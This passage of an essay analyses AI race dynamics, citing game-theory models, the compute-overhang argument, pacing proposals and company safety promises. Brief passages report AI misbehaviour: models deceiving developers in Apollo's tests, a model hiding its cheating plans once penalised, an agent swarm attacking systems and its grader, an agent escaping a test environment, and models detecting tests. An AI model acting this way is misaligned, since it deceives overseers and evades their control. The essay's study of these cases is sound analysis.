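Gan's laboratories cannot change course halfway, so none of them can slow down on condition that the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can, because each chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety advances at a constant fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached, but above it both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

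The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does best by doing what it expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profit that each firm gives up if both slow down to the speed of safety. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is more because its rival keeps advancing. Both cutoffs fall when safety advances faster, because firms have less speed to give up. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, they are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the maximum speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at 90% of the maximum. A constant hazard of 0.3 would therefore produce a race in the first case and restraint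 in the second.

The middle range is the most awkward for the preemption argument. Both firms would rather pace than race, but either could be right to race if it is sure that the other will. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that races regardless earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. The belief that someone will build it anyway can therefore be self-fulfilling in that range. Above the upper cutoff, that belief is no longer a good reason to race, because a firm gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival is determined to race.

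Pacing also depends on where the leader starts. If the leader is already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much, so the leader keeps racing. Nobody knows whether today's companies are already that far ahead. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms gave any weight to the harm a disaster does to others.

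Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its strongest models for a while can build up a lead before the other notices, and in the middle range pacing may collapse if the delay is too long. Armstrong's model seems to imply the opposite, since its teams are safest when they know nothing. The results are compatible because Armstrong's teams can use knowledge only to decide how much risk to take in a single attempt to win, while these firms can use it to detect cheating and respond. Outside evaluators who report a company's hidden progress would help where firms can respond to cheating, but could do harm where teams have only one attempt.

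### Joining a race and closing a gap

A newcomer affects the number of competitors as well as the distances between them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed, and the AI that eventually arrives is more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still make sense for a firm that expects to suffer from a rival's AGI anyway.

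In Gan's model each new laboratory brings its own computing power, but the result is similar in the cases he calculated. Going from two racing laboratories to three raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. A careful newcomer would have to offset that increase before it reduced the overall risk. The three economists find that a cautious public entrant can make things better in some circumstances, which is a version of the preemption argument. But they assume that the entrant is cautious, and it has no private investors to satisfy.

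*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper about rival states, reaches a more complicated conclusion about gaps than Armstrong's formula suggests. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and at any point either can use the technology or wait to understand it better. In one example, a state that uses the most powerful version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster with each attempt, while a state that has learned more can use an equally powerful version with a 1% risk.

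Whether it is safer for the follower to catch up depends on how much it hates losing and how well its inferior version works:

- If both are low, neither state uses the technology until it is safe.
- At moderate levels, the follower waits while it is behind but uses the technology once it draws level, so catching up raises the risk.
- If both are high, the follower gambles while it is behind, so catching up lowers the risk.

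In Armstrong's model, the follower never gambles from behind, because the leader skips just enough precautions to make gambling pointless. In the later model by Stafford and colleagues, a lucky follower can win with an inferior system. A careful leader therefore can't assume that each extra month of lead makes the world safer. A longer lead may make a patient rival desperate, and Stafford and colleagues find that the danger drops again only when the follower is so far behind that it gives up. A state in second place could argue that helping it catch up would make it more careful. Greater enmity never lowers the risk in either model.

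Safety research can backfire in their model too. In an example with low enmity, both states hold back when the most powerful version has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, and both use it when the chance is below about 17%. Cutting that chance from 21% to 16% would lead both states to use it, making a disaster more likely overall. Gan finds a milder form of the same effect. When safety research becomes more productive, the racing laboratories in his model speed up and lose 26% to 34% of the benefit.

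### An experiment with human players

All these models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a racing game. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game, and the player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

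A winner who had chosen Unsafe could then lose everything. The chance of this loss rose in proportion to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. The 60% and 90% groups behaved nearly identically, and people's taste for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, did not predict what they did in the race. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

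The findings about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by a factor of about 1.8 if the opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance gave a factor of only 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, which left out the player's first choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Choosing Unsafe also moves players ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's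 position from differences between the players who reach it.

The experiment therefore gives fair support to the idea that people become reckless when their rivals are reckless, but little to the idea that falling behind makes them so. Every player had a rival, so the experiment could not measure the effect of competition itself. A reckless winner also lost its own money without harming the other player, whereas in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh a disaster harms everyone.

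Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players tend to adopt the strategies that earn the most. Some players are always Safe, some are always Unsafe, and two kinds copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players strongly favor higher-earning strategies, the always-Unsafe strategy does best at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that starts Safe at 90%. Many earlier evolutionary models of AI races left out the copier that starts Unsafe. The new model matched people's real choices best when players only weakly favored higher-earning strategies and often switched strategies at random, so the match does little to explain why people behaved as they did.

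### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The payoffs in the experiment also show how the same race can become several different games. Suppose each player decides once, at the start, to be Safe or Unsafe for a whole race of nine rounds. A player's average earnings, in units, are then:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
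| 30% | 59 | 85 | 5 | 48 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 95% | 59 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

At 10%, each player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other does. Two Unsafe players also do slightly better than two Safe ones, so they have no reason to regret the race, although people outside it might.

At 30% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player still does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the other chooses, so a promise to be Safe is worthless unless something enforces it. Both players end up with 48, when they could have had 59 if both had chosen Safe.

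At 60% the players are in a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each player does best by matching the other's choice of Safe or Unsafe. Neither wants to cheat a partner it trusts, so they need good evidence about each other. Grace's game, described earlier, is also a stag hunt at her assumed 50% chance of destruction, as is Fudenberg and Koh's model in its middle range.

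At 95%, a player does better by choosing Safe even if its rival chooses Unsafe. Racing is then a mistake for each player individually, so players who understand their situation don't need an agreement to avoid it.

With these payoffs, the dilemma begins at a maximum risk of about 13%, the stag hunt at 51%, and the range in which nobody should race at 92%. That last threshold would fall to 60% if a Safe player who lost kept 30 units instead of 5. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether second place in AI means a smaller market share or permanent subjection.

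Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest. They argue that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would provide most of the benefits expected from racing at a much smaller risk. Cooperation would make restraint more attractive and defeat less frightening, which moves a game down the table. But a state that doesn't believe cooperation is available is still choosing between 27 and 5.

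Other writers disagree about which game the AI race is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers use sliders to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment even though they acknowledge that AGI might cause a global catastrophe. Under standard investment theory, uncertainty should make them wait. He explains the acceleration as a preemption game, in which each side moves early to avoid being second.

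The effect of a unilateral pause also depends on the type of game. In a stag hunt, one company's visible pause may be the evidence the others were waiting for, as Irving hopes. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the others take advantage of the pause. Repetition can change this. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing later can hold both firms to joint pacing when it is worth more to each of them than a race.

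The players may also disagree about the danger. If one believes the maximum risk is 30% and the other believes it is 60%, the optimist chooses Unsafe. If the pessimist knows this, it does better by choosing Unsafe too, because its expected payoff is 27 instead of 5. One optimist is then enough to start a race between the two, and this is the situation the preemption argument fits best. The argument no longer works if the pessimist puts the risk at 95%.

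### Differences in carefulness

The preemption argument works only if the careful actor is safer than its rival, but almost all of these models assume that the competitors are alike. Armstrong's teams all have the same level of enmity and the same view of disaster. Gan's laboratories differ only when he forces one to slow down, and the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have the same profits and the same fear of losing them. In terms of the earlier test, *r* − *c* is zero except for differences that the race itself creates. Such models can show how speed changes the danger, but not whether a better winner is worth the added danger.

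Armstrong's model gives a rough estimate of how much safety a careful leader can keep when its rival ignores the danger and takes no precautions. The leader wins only if its capability minus its safety is at least equal to the rival's capability, so its safety can be no greater than the gap in capability between them. With a gap of 0.2, the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.2, half of what it could keep against a rival as worried as it is. The chance of disaster is then 80% if the careful team wins, compared with 100% if the careless team were in front.

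The careful team's better character is therefore worth 20 points, the same as its lead. At a gap of 0.5 it would be worth 50 points, and with no gap it would be worth nothing, because the careful team could win only by behaving exactly like the careless one. This is a good argument for lengthening an existing lead, but a poor one for a careful company that expects to win narrowly.

Even this calculation assumes that the careful team would use its lead for safety if it could. A real company might use it to grow instead, or become less cautious while getting ahead. The models can't represent either possibility, or the difference between an actor that is careful and one that only believes it is.

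The models also assume that developers know how much they must give up to become safer. Armstrong's teams give up part of their score, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms wait, since safety advances at a steady rate on its own. In Gan's model, the 69-month takeoff is safer than the 18-month one only because researchers keep learning how to make AI safe. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only add months of danger, and the laboratories would not choose to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

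## Whether extra time makes AI safer

How much a slower takeoff helps depends on what researchers learn in the extra months. Some supporters of speed expect them to learn little, because safety research needs models that don't exist yet. Others expect computing power to build up during a pause and AI capabilities to jump suddenly when it ends.

### Safety research and the strongest models

Anthropic argued in its 2023 *Core Views* that some safety methods, and convincing evidence of danger, require large models. It added that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers have to see how a method's results change as models grow.

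Anthropic gave Constitutional AI as one example of a method that needs a capable model. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow a list of written principles, then trains on the results. Anthropic tested it in 2022 on models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By early 2024, engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had used it on a model with 7 billion. The method needed a certain level of ability, but small models reached it in little more than a year.

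Several important safety results came from systems much weaker than the best of their day. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out how to train AI from human preferences, using small networks that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip after a person compared about 900 pairs of its attempts. Developers later used the same technique to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In 2023, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University used small open models to find strings of apparent nonsense that made the models answer requests they were trained to refuse. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single pattern of internal activity that controlled refusals in 13 open models.

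Other research started on small models and later moved to large ones. In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers split the internal activity of a tiny one-layer model into thousands of interpretable features. Seven months later they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features related to deception and dangerous code. They needed a large model to find those features, although they had developed the method without one.

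Some findings did depend on the best models available. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, gave six leading models a goal and a chance to reach it by deceiving their developers. Five did so in at least some of the tests. Nobody could have run this experiment on the models of 2020. But Apollo ran the tests as an outside group, and one of the five models was a version of Llama whose weights anyone could download.

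Access to training is harder to replace. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers penalised a frontier model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. Only someone who controls the training of such a model can learn this directly. That year, Anthropic tested the value of access by training a hidden aim into a model and asking four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed.

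Safety researchers often need a model above some fixed level of ability, or a developer's cooperation, but they seldom need to work for the leading developer. In late 2025, researchers using the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the frontier. Embedding outside researchers in a company can also give them access to model training without adding another competitor.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for the newest model, which may behave in ways that no earlier model did. Someone has to study it before anyone relies on it. That is a reason to spend time on each new model, but a company hurrying to start the next one has less time to spend.

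### AI that does alignment research

Plan C depends on strong models doing much of the research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents work on ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

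In this study, a strong AI did research on a weak one. The result supports the plan of reaching capable AI quickly so that it can help with alignment. It also suggests that developers have already reached a useful stage of that plan, so they don't need another race to get agents that can do this work.

For each failure, the agents also had a score that showed whether a method worked, an advantage they will not always have. An AI that hides its aims from every test would get good scores, so an agent working from those scores would have nothing to improve. Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones.

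A more basic difficulty is that agents able to do alignment research can also make models more capable. Suppose dangerous AI is *D* months away at the present speed of research. Let AI multiply the speed of capability research by *k* and the speed of alignment research by *m*. The amount of alignment work that gets done before the danger arrives, measured in months at today's speed, is

*Dm*/*k*

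If *D* is 12 months and AI makes both capability and alignment research four times as fast, the danger arrives in three months, and alignment researchers have done 12 months' worth of work by then, the same as without AI. They get 24 months' worth if a rule holds capability research to twice its present speed, but only six if capability research becomes eight times as fast. Automation helps when alignment research speeds up more than capability research, so a company that races to build automated researchers still has to keep most of them off the work that would earn it the most money.

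Some safety work will not speed up much. Legislatures still have to debate bills, and people still have to decide whether to believe what the agents report. A faster schedule leaves less time for both.

### The overhang argument

Training a model takes computing power, and factories keep making chips even when no one is training. If developers stop training for a year but keep buying chips, they will end it with a much larger stock. They can then skip the intermediate sizes and train a far bigger model than their last one. The pause delays nothing in the long run, and researchers lose the chance to study the models that were skipped.

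Altman made a version of this argument in a February 2023 essay about OpenAI's plans. He thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. If it came soon, there would be "less of a compute overhang", so it could not improve as suddenly, and people would have longer to learn how to make it safe.

OpenAI then tried to greatly increase the supply of chips. The investment firm Foundation Capital's article *Has AI scaling hit a limit?* describes OpenAI as seeking trillions of dollars for chip production around the world. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal had put the figure at up to $7 trillion. Critics saw a contradiction, since Altman had wanted AGI to arrive while chips were scarce and was now trying to make them plentiful.

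The best reply is that an overhang consists of unused chips, and OpenAI intended to use its chips at once. This only partly answers the objection, because a bigger stock of chips makes any later pause more likely to end in a jump. A new method that made every chip ten times as useful would also have a larger effect in a world with more chips, even if none of them had ever been idle.

Suppose computing power doubles every six months, a developer uses all of it for training, and the developer pauses for a year. Call the starting amount 1. Without the pause, training would use 4 units after a year. With it, the outcome depends on what happens to the chips:

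| During the pause | Available when training resumes | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock keeps doubling every six months | 4 | None |
| Chip stock doubles once | 2 | 6 months |
| Chip stock does not grow | 1 | 12 months |

In the top row, the developer jumps from 1 unit to 4 at once if it can use all the new chips in a single training run. It may not be able to, because larger runs fail in new ways that engineers have to learn to handle. If the size of its training runs instead doubles every two months after the pause, the developer needs six months to catch up with its stock of chips. It reaches 4 units four months later than it would have without the pause, and each intermediate size appears for a while before the next.

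Ideas can accumulate as well. Suppose better methods normally double the value of each chip every year, and that this progress continues at half speed during a one-year pause because nobody can test ideas at full scale. When training resumes, effective computing power is 5.7 times what it was before the pause, instead of 8 times. Since effective computing power normally doubles every four months, the twelve-month pause causes a lasting delay of two months.

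The jump is therefore large if factories keep supplying chips, researchers keep collecting ideas, and training can expand at once. A pause that covers only large training runs lets the supply of chips and ideas keep growing. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. On that estimate, more than nine-tenths of the delay disappears because research continues. They think the model slightly understates the effect.

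The overhang argument is good against a narrow pause but much weaker against a broad one, which could also slow chip purchases or limit how fast training may grow after the pause ends. A limit on growth would prevent a jump by companies that obeyed it, but a company that broke the rule could still use the idle chips, so an overhang makes cheating more dangerous even if it never produces a jump.

### Amodei's change of view

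Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models a "gold mine" for such research. He believes that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

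Amodei also had two new reasons for alarm. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with no worse aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

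Amodei makes two claims, one about what researchers can learn and one about how close the danger is. The second would justify slowing down even if research had become no more productive. The first looks too strong when applied to 2023. The work on nonsense strings and on readable features dates from that year, and six more months of it would have had some value. Governments and companies could also have used the time to hire evaluators, protect model weights and prepare the laws that Amodei now wants. His claim is more convincing for agents, because nobody could have studied a swarm like OpenAI's using the models of 2023.

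Amodei's comparison matters most if only a limited amount of delay is possible. A month spent studying informative models is worth more than a month spent waiting for them, so if there can be only one pause, it should come later. But if an early pause would not have changed the chance of a later one, its lower value was no reason to refuse it. An early pause might even have helped by giving companies and governments some practice at slowing down.

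### How to measure a slower pace

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now say they want a slower pace. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply to the September essay. He agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic. The companies differ more over what to limit than over whether to slow down.

Amodei's plan begins with evaluators inside each company who can check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Coordination with authoritarian governments would follow as far as possible. In November he added a specific speed limit, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly better model to improve future ones.

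This rule acts on recursive self-improvement directly, so less of the delay should be lost than when a single training run is paused. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it applied throughout that period. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do, and his own estimate that the 14-day wait would gain twelve weeks assumes that no overhang builds up during each wait.

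Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed a different approach on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI, but they want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and they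 say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower number means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what AI can do comes from this ability to predict, whatever techniques developers add later. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities when models score between about 0.68 and 0.70 on a collection of OpenAI's own code, though he does not know what they will be.

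OpenAI's figures also show that a limit might have little time to work. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A model would take about eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

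Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own scores and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is a poor limit by itself. It measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well and teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Kaplan's concerns, that companies could use the extra time to find better ways to train models. This is a version of the overhang argument in which training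 ideas, rather than chips, accumulate.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining scores but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025. Such a limit would matter much more now that pretraining is improving quickly again.

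In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways to improve their models.

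Different companies' models are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models assign a passage the same probability *p*, with −ln *p* = 70. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.54 and appears to be far past the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this if everyone used the same text and nobody trained on it.

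Another approach is to limit the effort put into capability research instead of its results. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record what they use their chips for and reduce the share that goes to capability research. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20% and customers get 51%, which leaves up to 29% for safety and everything else. The rule could therefore provide computing power for a great deal of automated alignment research. If total computing power doubles every six months, however, the cut sets capability research back by only about ten months' growth, and the computing power it receives then grows as fast as before. When the rule ends, a company could switch chips back from its customers and more than triple its capability research at once.

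Somebody also has to decide what counts as capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let a company relabel its most useful experiments as safety work. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a company does, because it would stop companies from using their remaining chips for safety and would limit outside access to models, which helps spread power and information.

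| Proposal | What it limits | How progress could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Researchers carry on with the previous model |
| Perplexity limit (OpenAI) | Pretraining | More reinforcement learning, and better methods saved for later |
| Smaller share of chips (Dean and Larsen) | Computing power for capability research | Growth in the total number of chips, and more efficient methods |

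Combining a pretraining limit with a cap on the chips used for capability research would close some of these gaps. A company under both would find it harder to make up for the pretraining limit with reinforcement learning.

### Fast early, slow late

A person can consistently argue for going fast in 2023 and slowing down in 2026 if safety research becomes more productive as models improve. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" also recommends early speed followed by a slowdown. But going fast early leaves less time, and the later slowdown has to make up enough of the loss.

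Suppose a month of alignment research on current models achieves as much as three months of the research people could do in 2023. If racing brought dangerous AI forward by a year, it took away twelve months of early research, and developers would later need to delay dangerous AI by at least four months to make up for it. A six-week delay would recover about four of the twelve months if it held up dangerous capabilities by the full six weeks. If it holds them up by two or three days, as Lifland's group estimates, it recovers about one week.

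Even a favourable result would not show that developers needed to go fast early, because they could have gone slowly in both periods. Anyone who defends early speed also has to give a reason why going slowly then would have been worse, such as an overhang, another danger or a rival. The early race may also make it harder to slow down later. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself.

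It is harder to know when to switch from going fast to slowing down than to justify the switch afterwards. One possible signal is that models are good enough to teach researchers about deception, and Apollo's experiment suggests that they were by December 2024, 21 months before Amodei's essay. Another is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but that happens much later, when research is moving faster and each month of delay is harder to arrange. The best time to slow down is between those two points, after models become informative and before they become dangerous, but nobody knew in advance how long that period would last.

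Waiting for unmistakable evidence of danger is also risky. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing or training them, and the main current methods of checking their alignment to get worse. If he is right, good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence of safety, and a developer that keeps going until a test fails may build a dangerous model without any test failing.

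The timing of a slowdown also affects who benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but points out that Amodei called for a slower pace when Anthropic was winning, and that the proposals all suit the company. A limit that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's position. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. The timing of his call is a reason for someone other than the leading company to decide when to slow down, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

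A rule written in advance would make that decision depend less on anyone's motives. As one condition for going past the first limit, Pachocki suggests that researchers develop a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. An outside evaluator could check whether they had done so. A fixed date would be easier to check, but it would allow developers to resume whether or not they had learned anything.

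## Whether the careful actor stays careful

A rule written in advance helps only if the company that wrote it follows it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop racing under certain conditions. The history of those promises is some of the best evidence on whether a careful actor stays safer than its rivals while racing.

### Several careful actors at once

Every developer in a race can believe that it is the careful one. OpenAI's founders believed they were more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders believed they were more careful than OpenAI. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not know whether Anthropic's approach was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

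Suppose three laboratories have equal chances of being first, and each carries an actual 20% risk of catastrophe. Each estimates its own risk at 10% and the others' at 30%. Speeding up would raise a laboratory's chance of winning by ten points and add one point of risk, whoever wins. By the test given earlier, each laboratory calculates that speeding up would remove two points of risk and add one, so all three speed up. Their chances of winning stay equal, and the risk rises from 20% to 23%. The risk would also rise by three points if one of the laboratories were right about itself and its rivals.

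Honest mistakes can start a race even among people with no vanity or greed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of altruists, any of whom can take a step that affects all the others. The unilateralist's curse is that if each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group.

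Suppose five well-meaning laboratories are each deciding whether to start a race that would do more harm than good. They judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that the race would be beneficial. If any one of them can start it, the chance that it starts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would be about 6%. The laboratory that starts the race is also likely to be the one that most overestimates the race's benefits. To reduce the chance that the race starts to 20% when any one laboratory can start it, each would have to be strict enough to make the mistake only 4.4% of the time.

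Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. Members of a group could follow it by deliberating together, giving more weight to others' disagreement, or deferring to the group even when they privately remain convinced they are right. Deliberating together would be legally difficult for AI companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, notes that companies which agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability.

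The example exaggerates the problem if the laboratories' errors overlap, as they probably do, since their staff read the same essays and move between laboratories. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a race would be only 20%, though a vote would then give no protection. The curse also applies much less to pausing. One laboratory can start a race by itself but can't end one by stopping, so a mistaken pause affects everyone else less than a mistaken start does.

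### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also gave a reason to race in the Charter, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough.

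Altman still cited the promise five years later, in his February 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He described the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not include the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods when the company will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival. The documents don't fully support that report, since OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June. Altman did not explain the omission, although he promised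 in the same text to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the promise out. Altman now argues that many people should share control of superintelligence, and Desmarais quotes his comparison of AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's November proposal for common limits that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Helping the leading company finish first would make that concentration more likely. But the same reasoning counts against OpenAI trying to finish first.

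OpenAI has not acted on its promise to help a rival that is close to AGI, and it could easily avoid doing so because it decides for itself whether the rival shares its values, how close the rival is, and what counts as AGI. If Altman does not know whether Anthropic's approach is safe, he has a reason not to help, even if Anthropic is a year from building AGI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and specified the safeguards a model would need at each one. If its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

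The promise always had an exception, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case it would also make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act.

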